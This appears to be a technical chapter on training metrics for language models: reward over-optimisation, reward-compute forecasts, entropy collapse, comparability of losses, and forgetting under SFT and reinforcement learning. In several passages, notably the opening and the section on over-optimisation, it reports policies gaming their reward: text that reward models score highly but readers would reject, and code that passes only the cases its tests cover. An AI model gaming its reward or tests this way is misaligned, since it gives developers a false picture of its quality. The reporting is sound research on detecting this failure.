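When the team read the summaries, they found that the policy had run whole sentences together without spaces. The reward model had probably seen very little text like this in training, so its scores for these summaries were unreliable. PPO worked correctly in both runs, since it increased the reward it was given.

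The judge was a GPT model, and the smallest reward model had already often disagreed with GPT-3.5. Some of the low preference rate may reflect that disagreement, but no reader would want a summary without spaces. Someone following Hugging Face's advice to watch the reward after the KL penalty would have missed the failure. The KL curve was a warning sign, and reading a few dozen samples would have confirmed the failure.

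### Over-optimisation and the square root of KL

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines over-optimisation as a regime in which raising the proxy reward lowers the true reward. Measuring it with people would require fresh human judgements at many points in many runs, so Gao and colleagues used a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model instead of human judges.

The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses. The team used most of these labels to train proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then trained a 1.2-billion-parameter policy with PPO against each proxy, without a KL penalty, and recorded the proxy and gold scores as the policy moved away from its starting point. The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell.

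Write d for the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy. The gain in gold score fitted the formula

$$R_{\text{gold}} = d\,(a - b\ln d),$$

where a and b are constants fitted for each proxy. Setting the slope to zero puts the peak at ln d = a/b − 1. The gold score is back at its starting level when ln d = a/b, so d is then e times its value at the peak and the KL is e², or about 7.4, times as large. The table uses a = 1 and b = 0.4 as an illustration.

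| KL, nats | d | Gain in gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.0 | 1.45 |
| 20 | 4.5 | 1.79 |
| 64 | 8.0 | 1.35 |
| 148 | 12.2 | 0 |

The team acknowledges that the formula can't be right very close to the start, where its slope is infinite. Elsewhere it fitted well, and the constants changed smoothly with the size of the proxy. For PPO, a was nearly the same for every proxy and b was smaller for larger ones, so the gold score peaked higher and later with a larger proxy. The size of the policy mattered less. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less than the smaller one, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL.

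Gao and colleagues explain the shape of the curve with two kinds of error. The first is ordinary noise. If the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, and the noise has a third of the gold score's variance, the gold score rises on average by only three quarters as much as the proxy score. Under their assumptions, this kind of error slows the rise of the gold score but can't reverse it. They attribute most of the fall to the second kind, which appears when the policy writes text unlike the proxy's training data. For example, a proxy might keep giving longer answers higher scores past the length at which they stop being better.

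A KL penalty raised the proxy score at a given divergence without improving the gold score. Its effect was equivalent to stopping training early, although the team warns that this result may depend on their settings.

Other developers can't take a safe KL value from these curves, because the constants depend on the proxy and its training data. The KL needed for a given effect depends on the optimization method too. Gao and colleagues also tested best-of-n sampling, which generates n responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Its divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n, which is only 10 nats when picking the best of 60,000 responses. PPO needed far more KL for a similar effect.

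A larger limitation of the experiment is that the gold model is a reward model from the same GPT-3 family as the proxies, so they may share errors that people would notice. However, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) also fitted the experiment's formula to win rates judged by GPT-4 for DPO and similar methods, with half the error of a quadratic in KL.

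In a real run, the log contains the proxy score but no gold score. Developers can approximate the gold curve by having people or an independent model judge a few checkpoints and plotting their scores against the square root of KL. If the curve has started to bend down, they can stop or collect new comparisons on the current policy's responses. Under simplifying assumptions, Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting a run into k stages, with a new reward model for each, adds bd ln k to the final gold score. They expect the formula to fail when k is large.

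### Reward against compute

When a program checks the answers, the reward on held-out prompts becomes a much better guide, and developers can even forecast it. Khatri and colleagues fitted held-out pass rates to an S-shaped curve:

$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^{B}}.$$

C is the compute spent in GPU-hours, R₀ is the starting pass rate, and A is the level at which the run plateaus. C_mid is the compute needed for half the total gain, and B sets how steep the rise is.

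The paper's largest run trained an 8-billion-parameter model for 100,000 GPU-hours. An S-shaped curve fitted to the first 50,000 hours closely matched the second half and predicted a plateau of 0.645. A power law fitted to the same data predicted that the model would eventually answer everything correctly. Leaving out the first 5,000 hours lowered the power law's prediction to 0.74, but the S-shaped curve still gave 0.645. Three repeated runs of the same recipe suggested a margin of error of about 0.02 for the plateau.

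Such fits are useful because the run with the higher pass rate early in training may not have the higher one at the end. The table uses the published constants for two batch sizes, measured in responses per update, and an assumed starting pass rate of 0.35 for both runs.

| Batch size | C_mid | B | A | Pass rate at 4,000 hours | At 16,000 hours | At 100,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 768 | 2,542 | 1.92 | 0.610 | 0.53 | 0.60 | 0.61 |
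| 2,048 | 10,909 | 1.70 | 0.645 | 0.40 | 0.54 | 0.64 |

A developer who compared the two runs at 16,000 hours would choose the smaller batch and end up with the worse model.

The evidence supports forecasts up to about twice the compute used for the fit, but is much weaker beyond that. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) compared the S-shaped curve with a simpler law in which reward rises with the logarithm of compute. Both fitted the observed data almost perfectly. Their forecasts were reliable up to twice the compute in mathematics, but varied more in coding and planning. The two curves must eventually diverge because the logarithm has no ceiling, so a good fit to the early part of a run doesn't show where reward will plateau. The fits also assume a stable run, and several of the recipes that Khatri and colleagues compared broke down before reaching the compute that their curves covered.

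### Entropy collapse

Entropy is harder to interpret than the held-out reward, and it falls in most of these runs. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a feedback loop behind the fall. Training makes successful responses more likely, so the policy samples fewer alternatives and produces fewer new successes. Training then reinforces an even narrower set of responses. Entropy collapse is the point where almost all the probability is on a few tokens and exploration has largely stopped.

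Not every update lowers entropy. If a model answers "yes" with probability 0.8 and "no" otherwise, its entropy is 0.50 nats. Rewarding "yes" until its probability reaches 0.9 lowers the entropy to 0.33, but rewarding "no" until the probability of "yes" drops to 0.7 raises it to 0.61. Decreases are more common because a capable model's likely answers are more often right. Consistent with this, *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) finds that tokens with positive advantages are the main cause of entropy collapse.

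Cui and colleagues proposed in 2025 that entropy predicts performance. *No Free Lunch* (2025) gives their formula, here with relabelled constants, as R = c − k e^H, where R is performance, H is entropy, and c and k are fitted. The formula implies that performance reaches a ceiling of c − k when entropy falls to zero. According to *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* (2025), a blog post about this work, entropy had fallen by 73% after the first 200 steps, and the models had made 76% of their eventual gain by then. These results came from eleven models trained without a KL penalty.

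That regularity is striking, but any two curves that each move steadily in one direction will be correlated, whatever the cause. Later comparisons between runs give less support for a link between entropy and performance. Khatri and colleagues' runs with batches of 768 and 2,048 had nearly identical entropy at every step, yet the larger batch did much better on outside benchmarks throughout. In *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026), the GTPO method drove entropy close to zero early in training, and its 7-billion-parameter model still scored 71.0% on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. The best method in that comparison scored 77.2%, and preserving more entropy didn't consistently improve accuracy.

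Controlling entropy may still help. Cui and colleagues' two methods, Clip-Cov and KL-Cov, restrain updates on the few tokens that would lower entropy most. verl's *Recipe* page for these methods reports average gains over GRPO of 2.0% for a 7-billion-parameter model and 6.4% for a 32-billion-parameter model. These gains don't make entropy a good score for ranking runs, but a sudden change in entropy is a reason to check the held-out reward and some samples.

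*Not All Entropy Is Equal* reports a run with Clip-Cov that failed for another reason. The 7-billion-parameter model's MATH500 score fell from 60.8% at step 3,600 to 0.2% at step 4,000 and never recovered. Its responses had grown until they hit the token limit, and the share that contained a final answer in the required format fell from 95.2% to 1.0%. Nearly every response in a group was marked wrong, so most updates gave the model no differences in reward to learn from.

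### Whether checkable rewards remove the problem

Rewards computed by a program avoid one cause of over-optimisation, the errors a learned reward model makes on unfamiliar text. A checker that compares a final number with the right answer gives the same result however strange the rest of the response becomes. Yuan and colleagues call such a reward "non-hackable", which is fair for a final number but too strong for code, because the model's code can pass tests by handling only the cases they cover.

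A checker also makes failures like the Clip-Cov collapse easier to see, because the reward falls when the model stops giving correct answers. In Huang and colleagues' failed runs, by contrast, the reward model gave high scores to unreadable text.

A correct reward can still be an incomplete measure of what developers want. In Khatri and colleagues' runs with smaller batches, results on outside benchmarks stopped improving early, even though the pass rate on held-out prompts from the training distribution kept rising. The checker applied the same rules throughout, so the model was probably getting better at one collection of problems in ways that didn't carry over to others. This stall is milder than the decline in Gao and colleagues' gold score, but the training reward doesn't reveal it.

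The choice of metric can also change which run looks best. In *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, DAPO had the highest MATH500 accuracy among the 7-billion-parameter models when each gave its single most likely answer. Two other methods did better when a problem counted as solved if any of 64 attempts was right, scoring 94.8% and 94.0% against DAPO's 92.6%. Scoring one answer per problem doesn't show how many problems a model can solve with repeated attempts, or whether its confidence matches its accuracy. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* found that confidence matched accuracy less well in runs with more severe entropy collapse.

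Checkable rewards therefore reduce the problem but don't remove it. Developers still need tests that come from outside the training distribution and measure the qualities the checker ignores.

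## When loss values from different stages can be compared

Two loss values are comparable only if they come from the same loss function, on the same text, with the same token mask, averaging, prompt format and tokeniser. If only the tokenisers differ, converting both values to bits per byte can make them comparable. Values logged at different stages almost never meet these conditions, because each stage has its own data and often its own formula. A valid comparison requires separately measuring how well every checkpoint predicts the same held-out text, using the same loss calculation.

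A loss of 0.69 means different things at different stages. In SFT, it is a respectable result, because the model gives the response tokens a typical probability of 0.5. In reward model training, it is no better than random guessing, and in DPO, it is the starting loss of every run. In PPO with whitened advantages, a policy loss of 0.69 would suggest that something had gone badly wrong.

| Values compared | Comparable? | Reason |
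|---|---|---|
| Two pretraining runs | Yes, on a shared held-out text | Both are cross-entropy over all tokens; different tokenisers require bits per byte |
| Pretraining and SFT | Not as logged | The formula is the same, but the text, mask and prompt format differ |
| SFT and SFT on other data | No | Some responses are easier to predict than others |
| SFT and reward model | No | One is in nats per token, the other in nats per comparison |
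| Reward model and DPO | Partly, on the same held-out pairs | Both measure how well margins predict human choices, but DPO's margins also depend on β |
| SFT and PPO | No | SFT's loss measures prediction of fixed text; PPO's measures change since the last rollout |
| PPO and PPO | No, even within one run | Each rollout brings new text, new advantages and a new zero point |

Accuracy on the same pairs is safer than loss for comparing a reward model with a DPO model. Changing β rescales a trained DPO model's margins without changing their signs, so it affects the loss but not the accuracy.

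Prompt format is the easiest condition to overlook. Chat models are trained on conversations with special markers around each turn, and these markers rarely or never appear in pretraining data. Scoring both models with the markers disadvantages the pretrained model, while scoring both without them disadvantages the chat model, so it is worth reporting results for both formats.

### Scoring every checkpoint on one text

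To compare losses across stages validly, a developer picks text that no stage trained on, runs each checkpoint over it, and averages the negative log-probabilities of the same tokens each time. The checkpoints don't generate any text. Dropout has to be off and the temperature set to 1, since both settings change the probabilities.

Using the same documents also removes most of the noise from the comparison. Suppose the loss has a standard deviation of 0.5 nats across documents, but the change in loss between two checkpoints has a standard deviation of only 0.05. With 1,000 documents, the standard error is 0.016 nats for each average loss and 0.0016 for the difference, so a rise of 0.01 nats is easy to detect.

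Post-training usually keeps the pretrained tokeniser, apart from a few added markers, so checkpoints of one model are easy to compare, unlike models from different families. *Towards Robust Reinforcement Learning for Small-Scale Language Model Agents* (2026) reports perplexities of 24.3 for SmolLM2-360M-Instruct and 25.8 for Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct on reference text from Wikitext-103. If these are ordinary per-token perplexities, the losses are 3.19 and 3.25 nats. The two families use different tokenisers, and the order would reverse in bits per byte if Qwen's tokens were just over 2% longer on average. The paper rightly lists reward model scores in a separate column, since they have different units.

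Loss on a fixed text can also determine when to stop training. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) pretrained models of 6 million parameters at different learning rates until each reached 3.2 nats on English text. It then fine-tuned them at different learning rates until each reached the same loss on Spanish text. Matching the losses means that a model can't seem to forget less just because it learned less Spanish. A high learning rate in pretraining and a low one in fine-tuning led to the least forgetting.

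### Fixed text and a model's own text

Post-training tends to raise the loss on fixed text and lower it on the model's own text. *Predicting vs. Acting* (Li, Shi et al., 2024) compared the base versions of Llama 2 and OLMo with versions adapted by RLHF. The RLHF versions had higher perplexity across nine collections of text, including web pages and news stories published after the models were built. Their perplexity was higher even on chat and instruction data, which resembles RLHF training data. The gap remained after further training of both versions on text from each collection.

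The RLHF versions had lower perplexity on their own text than the base models had on theirs. They assigned the most likely next token an average probability of nearly 0.9, compared with well below 0.7 for the base models.

This study compares the first stage with the last, so it doesn't show how much of the rise on fixed text came from SFT rather than later training. *More RLHF, More Trust?* (2024) measured each stage of Pythia-1.4B, but on the model's own responses to prompts from a toxicity test.

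| Stage | Perplexity on its own text | Loss, nats per token |
|---|---|---|
| Before SFT | 7.10 | 1.96 |
| After SFT | 6.32 | 1.84 |
| After PPO | 6.25 | 1.83 |
| After DPO | 6.15 | 1.82 |

These values are not comparable because each row uses different text. They estimate how predictable each model's own output is, and most of the change comes from SFT. A reader who mistook them for losses on a fixed text would conclude that every stage had made the model better at predicting language.

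### Why a rise need not mean a worse assistant

To predict text well, a model must match how often people write each answer, whereas an assistant should usually give the best answer. In the earlier example where people answer "yes" 70% of the time, raising a model's probability of "yes" from 0.7 to 0.9 raises its loss on human text from 0.611 to 0.765 nats. But its loss on its own answers falls to 0.325 nats, and if "yes" is correct, the model answers correctly 90% of the time instead of 70%.

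Perplexity can also increase during fine-tuning without any decline in the quality of the responses. *ABC Align* (2024) cites this finding from LIMA, a 2023 fine-tuning project.

If the base model wrote the fixed text, the average loss can only rise. Write π₀ for the base model and π for the trained one. The earlier formula for cross-entropy, with π₀ as the true distribution, gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_0}[-\ln\pi(y)] - \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_0}[-\ln\pi_0(y)] = D_{KL}(\pi_0\,\|\,\pi) \ge 0.$$

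The rise in loss therefore measures how far the model has moved, whether the move was good or bad. *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) found that the perplexity of the base model's solutions rose during reinforcement learning with checkable rewards, whether or not the solutions were correct. The formula guarantees that the average loss rises over all of the base model's solutions, but not over the correct ones alone, so the rise on correct solutions suggests that the model was settling on fewer ways to solve each problem.

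*Scaling Laws for Forgetting When Fine-Tuning Large Language Models* (2024) similarly measures forgetting as the cross-entropy between the fine-tuned model's predictions and the base model's. In its experiments, forgetting increased linearly as the fine-tuning loss fell. This measure also counts corrections as forgetting. If the base model had given "yes" a probability of 0.5 in the example above, and training corrected this to 0.7, the loss on human text would fall from 0.693 to 0.611, but the cross-entropy against the base model would rise from 0.693 to 0.780.

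A model's behaviour can also change a lot while its loss on fixed text rises only slightly. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) treats a model as a mixture of old and new behaviour. It proves that if SFT uses only new data, its loss is lowest when the old behaviour has zero weight, because that behaviour doesn't help to predict the new data.

Suppose the two behaviours produce entirely different documents and w has fallen to 0.01. The total loss on an old document is then 4.6 nats (−ln 0.01) higher than under the old behaviour alone, which is only 0.009 nats per token if the document has 500 tokens. Once the opening shows which kind of document it is, the model predicts the rest as well as before. But when the model generates its own documents, only 1% are of the old kind.

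### Whether SFT or reinforcement learning forgets more

The main comparisons of forgetting between SFT and reinforcement learning use benchmark scores, so they don't show how many nats each method adds to the loss on pretraining text. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained dozens of copies of Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on mathematics, science questions or tool use, with either SFT or GRPO, and tested each copy on six unrelated benchmarks. For similar gains in the new skill, scores on those benchmarks stayed nearly flat with GRPO but fell substantially with SFT, especially in the copies trained on mathematics. The GRPO runs had no KL penalty, so a penalty can't explain the difference.

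In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) found the same pattern in models of up to 8 billion parameters. They trained each model on one task and measured the average fall in accuracy on the others, including mathematics and safety tests. The responses used for SFT came from a larger model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. The table shows changes in percentage points, and a negative fall means accuracy rose.

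| Model and training task | SFT: gain on the task | SFT: fall elsewhere | GRPO: gain on the task | GRPO: fall elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, instruction following | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, general knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, arithmetic puzzles | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, instruction following | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
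| Qwen 2.5 7B, general knowledge | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, arithmetic puzzles | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

How much a model forgets during SFT depends partly on the training settings. When Chen and colleagues fine-tuned models on correct answers the models had generated themselves, a learning rate a tenth of the default reduced forgetting, but the models learned less of the new task, even with more epochs. All the models had already been instruction-tuned, so some of what they forgot came from earlier post-training rather than pretraining.

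Both teams conclude that the source of the responses affects forgetting more than the algorithm does. In reinforcement learning, the policy trains on responses it already finds fairly likely, so training tends to change its other behavior less. Chen and colleagues tested this by having the model write new SFT responses at the start of each epoch. This matched or beat ordinary SFT on the new task, with little or no forgetting. Shenfeld and colleagues fine-tuned a model on responses from one trained with reinforcement learning, and the fine-tuned model forgot no more than the one that wrote the responses.

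The two teams disagree about KL divergence. Shenfeld and colleagues propose that the divergence from the base model, measured on the new task, determines how much a model forgets. A curve based on D_KL(π₀‖π) explained 96% of the variation in forgetting across SFT and reinforcement learning in a toy image-classification task, and 71% with language models. In the toy task, they could also construct the SFT labels that would move the model least, and training on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning.

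Later results make this look like a tendency and not a law:

- Chen and colleagues found that the link did not always hold in their experiments.
- *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) reports a model trained with reinforcement learning that kept more of its earlier skills than the SFT model despite a larger KL divergence.
- *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) found a moderate positive correlation between KL and forgetting on one dataset and often a negative one on another. Each correlation used only six runs, so this is weak evidence either way.

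KL on the new task is cheap to log and worth watching, but it can't replace a direct test of the old skills.

SFT doesn't always cause more forgetting than reinforcement learning, either. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, a Qwen3 model fine-tuned on responses from a larger Qwen3 model beat the reinforcement learning models on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions outside the training domain. A Gemma model fine-tuned on the same responses forgot much more, probably because those responses were less like its own. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) points out that in one theoretical comparison, the SFT-like objective fits only new data, while the one representing reinforcement learning fits a mixture that includes old behaviour. The choice of target may therefore account for some of the difference.

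Mixing a little pretraining text into the fine-tuning data seems to prevent most of the rise in loss. Bethune, Grangier and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection*, report that as little as 1% is enough to stop a model forgetting its pretraining set. They fine-tuned with next-token prediction on text from a new domain, so the result may not hold for training on chat responses.

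A stable loss on pretraining text also doesn't guarantee stable skills. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025) measures retained knowledge by perplexity on C4, a web corpus, but notes that other factors may affect performance. *CapTrack* (2026) added general data to a legal fine-tuning mix and found less forgetting of some capabilities but more of others.

### SFT as a policy gradient

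The SFT loss equals the older policy-gradient loss, −Â ln π(y), when y is a demonstration y* and the advantage is 1. The SFT gradient is therefore also a policy gradient. The loss values stop agreeing once the policy writes its own responses or the software uses probability ratios, so plotting SFT and reinforcement learning losses on one axis is then misleading.

*GFT* (2026) derives a version in which the policy does write the responses. The reward is 1 if a response exactly matches the demonstration and 0 otherwise, and each response has a weight of 1/π(y). The expected gradient is then

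$$\sum_y \pi(y)\cdot\frac{1}{\pi(y)}\cdot\mathbb{1}[y=y^*]\,\nabla\ln\pi(y) = \nabla\ln\pi(y^*),$$

which is the SFT gradient with its sign flipped for maximising. The paper calls SFT a degenerate form of reinforcement learning with a very sparse reward and high variance. This would be true of software that really sampled responses and waited for a match. SFT reads the demonstration directly, so its gradient on a given example has no such sampling noise.

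The table applies this to the one-parameter model, with "yes" as the demonstration. It gives the PPO-style loss before any update, with an advantage of 1 and no whitening, so the loss is minus the probability ratio.

| Probability of the demonstration | SFT loss | PPO-style loss | Slope of both losses | Expected exact-match reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.303 | −1 | −0.9 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.693 | −1 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
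| 0.9 | 0.105 | −1 | −0.1 | 0.9 |

The slopes match in every row, as they always do when the ratio is 1. But the SFT loss falls by 2.2 nats from the first row to the last, while the other loss doesn't change. *Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT* (2026) makes the same distinction when it calls its policy loss for SFT a gradient surrogate, "not necessarily an equality of scalar objectives".

*On the Generalization of SFT* (2025) also compares the SFT and RL gradients. They differ only in where the response comes from and whether a reward multiplies its log-probability. Shenfeld and colleagues separated these differences by training a policy on its own answers with a reward of 1 for correct answers and 0 for the rest, which amounts to SFT on the correct ones. This preserved old skills about as well as GRPO did.

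Treating SFT as reinforcement learning can also suggest changes to the loss. *Online Self-Weighted Fine-Tuning* (2026) argues that SFT lacks a baseline, and subtracts the model's current probability of success from the constant reward of 1. In reinforcement learning, a baseline leaves the expected gradient unchanged because the policy generates the responses. SFT demonstrations come from elsewhere, so the subtraction changes the training objective. At a success probability of 0.9, it shrinks the gradient to a tenth of its former size, which may be a sensible way to train less on examples the model has already mastered. However, if the software logs the weighted loss, an example with that probability contributes 0.011 instead of 0.105, and the curve can't be compared with an ordinary SFT curve.

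### Mixed losses and PPO-ptx

Some runs add a cross-entropy term to a reinforcement learning objective, and the total then has no clear meaning. Ouyang and colleagues did this for InstructGPT because PPO had lowered its scores on public benchmarks. They called the method PPO-ptx, and its objective is

$$J(\pi) + \gamma_{\text{ptx}}\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_{\text{pretrain}}}[\ln\pi(x)],$$

where J is the KL-penalised reward from before, the second term is the log-probability of pretraining text, and the coefficient γ_ptx was 27.8. For each minibatch, the software computed the PPO gradient and the pretraining gradient one after the other and added them together.

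Suppose the pretraining loss is 2.5 nats per token and the PPO loss is −0.01. With a coefficient of 27.8 and losses averaged by token, the pretraining term adds 69.5 to the total. A change of 0.01 nats in the pretraining loss moves the total by 0.278, which is more than the total would move if the PPO loss fell from zero to its usual floor of −0.2. The total therefore mostly follows the pretraining loss, so the pretraining loss, PPO loss, reward and KL divergence each need their own plot.

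The table gives results for the 175-billion-parameter models. SQuADv2 and DROP are reading-comprehension tests scored by overlap with the right answer, and the translation test is scored by overlap with a reference translation. "Few-shot" means the prompt included solved examples.

| Test | GPT-3 | PPO | PPO-ptx |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2, few-shot | 69.75 | 51.95 | 69.93 |
| DROP, few-shot | 35.27 | 27.78 | 33.34 |
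| French to English, few-shot | 39.93 | 26.58 | 36.76 |
| SQuADv2, zero-shot | 64.30 | 43.68 | 59.85 |
| DROP, zero-shot | 27.53 | 13.08 | 15.23 |

Mixing reversed most of the few-shot regressions and made little difference to labelers' preferences. On DROP without solved examples, however, it recovered only 2 of the 14 points lost.

When Ouyang and colleagues tried a stronger KL penalty instead of the pretraining term, the regressions remained and the reward fell significantly. They used a 1.3-billion-parameter model and raised the penalty's coefficient to 2.0, a hundred times the default. The regressions probably remained because the penalty covers only responses to the training prompts, whereas the pretraining term directly trains the model to predict other kinds of text.

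The pretraining loss was still worth watching because it could rise despite the mixing. With four pretraining examples per reinforcement learning episode, it often rose throughout the run. The team settled on eight, which made training take twice as long as with PPO alone.

Mixed batches in supervised training have the same problem. In a test of training speed, *Forgetting in Language Models* combined new text and replayed old text in one batch and computed a single loss. Suppose each kind of text makes up half the tokens. If the loss on new text falls from 3.0 to 2.4 while the loss on old text rises from 2.6 to 2.9, the logged average falls from 2.80 to 2.65, so the log doesn't show that the model is forgetting the old text.

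### Reinforcement learning during pretraining

Since 2025, several teams have used reinforcement learning on ordinary pretraining text, so you can no longer tell what a loss means from the name of the stage alone. In *Reinforcement Pre-Training*, Dong, Dong and colleagues (2025) have the model reason before it predicts the next token, and reward it for a correct prediction. They report that this improves next-token accuracy, which keeps rising with more training compute.

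Even on the same text, two models can still have the same expected accuracy but different cross-entropy losses. If a model gives each of two successive tokens a probability of 0.5, its expected reward is 0.5 per token and its loss is 0.693. If the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1, the expected reward is the same but the loss is 1.204. A reward curve from this method therefore can't be converted into a pretraining loss.

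*RLP* (2025) uses a reward that is closer to cross-entropy. The model writes a chain of thought, and the reward is how much this raises the log-probability of the text that follows. If a thought raises the probability of the actual next token from 0.2 to 0.5, the reward is ln 2.5, or 0.92 nats. The method needs no answer checker, and it raised Qwen3-1.7B-Base's average score on eight mathematics and science benchmarks by 19%.

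This reward is in nats, but it is the difference between two losses and doesn't show how high either one is. Suppose the model later gives the token a probability of 0.5 without thinking and 0.6 after thinking. Both predictions have improved, yet the gain has dropped to 0.18 nats. A falling reward could therefore mean that the thoughts have become less useful, or only that the model's predictions without thinking have improved.

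*Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes another method of this kind, from a team at Tencent. These methods are unlikely to replace ordinary pretraining soon. The survey *Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Models* (2025) objects that Dong and colleagues' approach uses too many resources and needs a base model that can already reason well.

A developer can still compare such a model with an ordinary one on a fixed text, but has to decide whether the model may think first. If it may not, the loss is the usual cross-entropy. If it may, the fair estimate comes from averaging the token's probability over several sampled thoughts and then taking the negative logarithm. Averaging the separate losses would overstate the loss. Thinking also uses far more compute per token, so a lower loss doesn't show that the model would predict better than the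 ordinary one with the same compute.

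## Whether a lower loss at one stage predicts a better model after the next

Losses from different stages are on different scales, but one stage's loss can still help forecast the next stage's result, as long as candidate models with lower losses now tend to do better later. How well this works depends mostly on how the candidates differ. Loss is a good guide when they differ in size and compute, but much less reliable when they differ in training objective, in data, or in how often they were trained on the same examples.

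### Pretraining loss and performance on tasks

Scaling laws forecast loss, which matters to developers because a lower loss usually comes with better performance on tasks. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) finds that pretraining loss predicts task performance regardless of the size of the model or its dataset. A small model trained for a long time and a large one trained briefly should therefore perform about equally well if they reach the same loss.

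On some tasks, performance stays at the level of random guessing until the loss falls below a threshold. All-or-nothing scoring can make gradual improvement look like a threshold. If a model gets each token of a ten-token answer right with probability 0.5, it gets the whole answer right 0.1% of the time. At 0.8 per token the figure is 11%, and at 0.95 it is 60%. But thresholds have also appeared with continuous metrics, so scoring can't be the whole explanation. A developer whose small models all score at chance therefore can't tell from those scores how much further the loss has to fall.

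### Models of one size with different pretraining

Perplexity is a much worse guide when the candidates are all the same size. In *Can Pre-training Indicators Reliably Predict Fine-tuning Outcomes of LLMs?*, Zeng, Hui and colleagues (2025) continued pretraining a 1-billion-parameter model in 50 ways, using 100 billion tokens each time. They varied the training objective, the mix of sources and the filtering. They then fine-tuned every variant on three kinds of task and checked, for all 1,225 pairs, whether a measurement taken before fine-tuning predicted which one would perform better afterwards.

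| Measurement before fine-tuning | Commonsense reasoning | Questions with retrieved documents | Questions from memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary perplexity | 33% | 38% | 35% |
| Perplexity at filling gaps | 70% | 62% | 61% |
| Score on retrieval questions with five examples in the prompt | 70% | 77% | 70% |

Random guessing would be right half the time, so choosing the variant with the *higher* perplexity would have worked better than choosing the one with the lower. The training objectives probably explain much of this. Some variants were trained to predict the next token, and others to fill in missing stretches of text. Ordinary perplexity favours the first group because it measures next-token prediction, but training on filling gaps seems to have helped with fine-tuning on these tasks. The result is therefore weaker evidence about two models that were both trained on next-token prediction,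 the more common choice today.

A classifier that combined five such measurements identified the better model 73–75% of the time on variants it had not been trained on. It made more errors when the two fine-tuned models performed about equally well, so many of its errors would have led a developer to choose a model that was only slightly worse.

### Equal loss, different results

Even models with the same architecture and pretraining loss can perform differently after further training. Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022) showed this in *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream* using artificial text generated from known rules, which let them calculate the lowest possible loss. Their models predicted masked tokens from the text on both sides. To test what a model had learned, they froze it and trained only a new output layer to classify hidden features of the text.

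| Model | Pretraining loss, nats | Accuracy on task A | Accuracy on task B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained normally | 3.204 | 89.9% | 49.2% |
| Trained with an extra objective meant to spoil later tasks | 3.206 | 83.1% | 42.3% |
| Table of the true probabilities | 3.196 | 71.2% | 39.7% |

The table of true probabilities has the lowest possible loss and the worst accuracy on both tasks. A new output layer takes the model's internal state as input, and the loss doesn't measure how useful that state is.

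Liu and colleagues give an example with strings of matched brackets. A network can restore a hidden bracket by counting how many more brackets open than close, which takes two neurons, or by combining many random features that happen to give the right answer when the brackets match. Both solutions predict the hidden bracket perfectly, but only the counting solution also works on strings whose brackets don't match.

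They also found that larger models did better than smaller ones at nearly equal loss, and that accuracy kept rising when training continued after the loss had levelled off. They attribute this to flatness, which means that small changes to the parameters raise the loss only slightly. Text is partly unpredictable, so gradients stay noisy even at the lowest possible loss, and this noise gradually moves the parameters to flatter regions.

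These experiments show that models with equal losses can differ in important ways, but not how often this happens in practice. The differences were clearest near the loss floor, and large models trained on real text may be far from it. One of the comparison models was also deliberately designed to perform poorly.

### Longer pretraining and worse fine-tuning

*Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* reports an exception in real models. It compares fine-tuned checkpoints from a single OLMo-1B pretraining run, using the best learning rate for each checkpoint and averaging three fine-tuning runs. The base model kept improving up to 3 trillion tokens. But after instruction tuning on a dataset of conversations from Anthropic, the 3-trillion-token checkpoint scored up to 3% lower than the 2.3-trillion-token checkpoint on AlpacaEval, a test of instruction following, and about 2% lower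 on ARC, a set of science questions. Overall, it performed at the level of a checkpoint with half as much pretraining.

The paper attributes this to growing sensitivity, meaning that the same change to the parameters does more damage to a model that has trained for longer. Suppose longer pretraining lowers a base model's loss from 3.00 to 2.90 and then to 2.85, but fine-tuning raises that loss by 0.05, 0.10 and 0.20 respectively. The loss on pretraining text after fine-tuning is then 3.05, 3.00 and 3.05, so the last extension of pretraining improved the base model but made the fine-tuned model worse.

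Checkpoints from one run are also saved at different learning rates, which could have affected the result. The team therefore trained small models of 15 to 90 million parameters from scratch and lowered the learning rate to zero by the end of every run. When they added random noise of a fixed size to the parameters, perplexity rose more in the models that had been pretrained for longer. It also rose more in those models after fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate. A smaller learning rate reduced the increase but often left the model worse at the new task.

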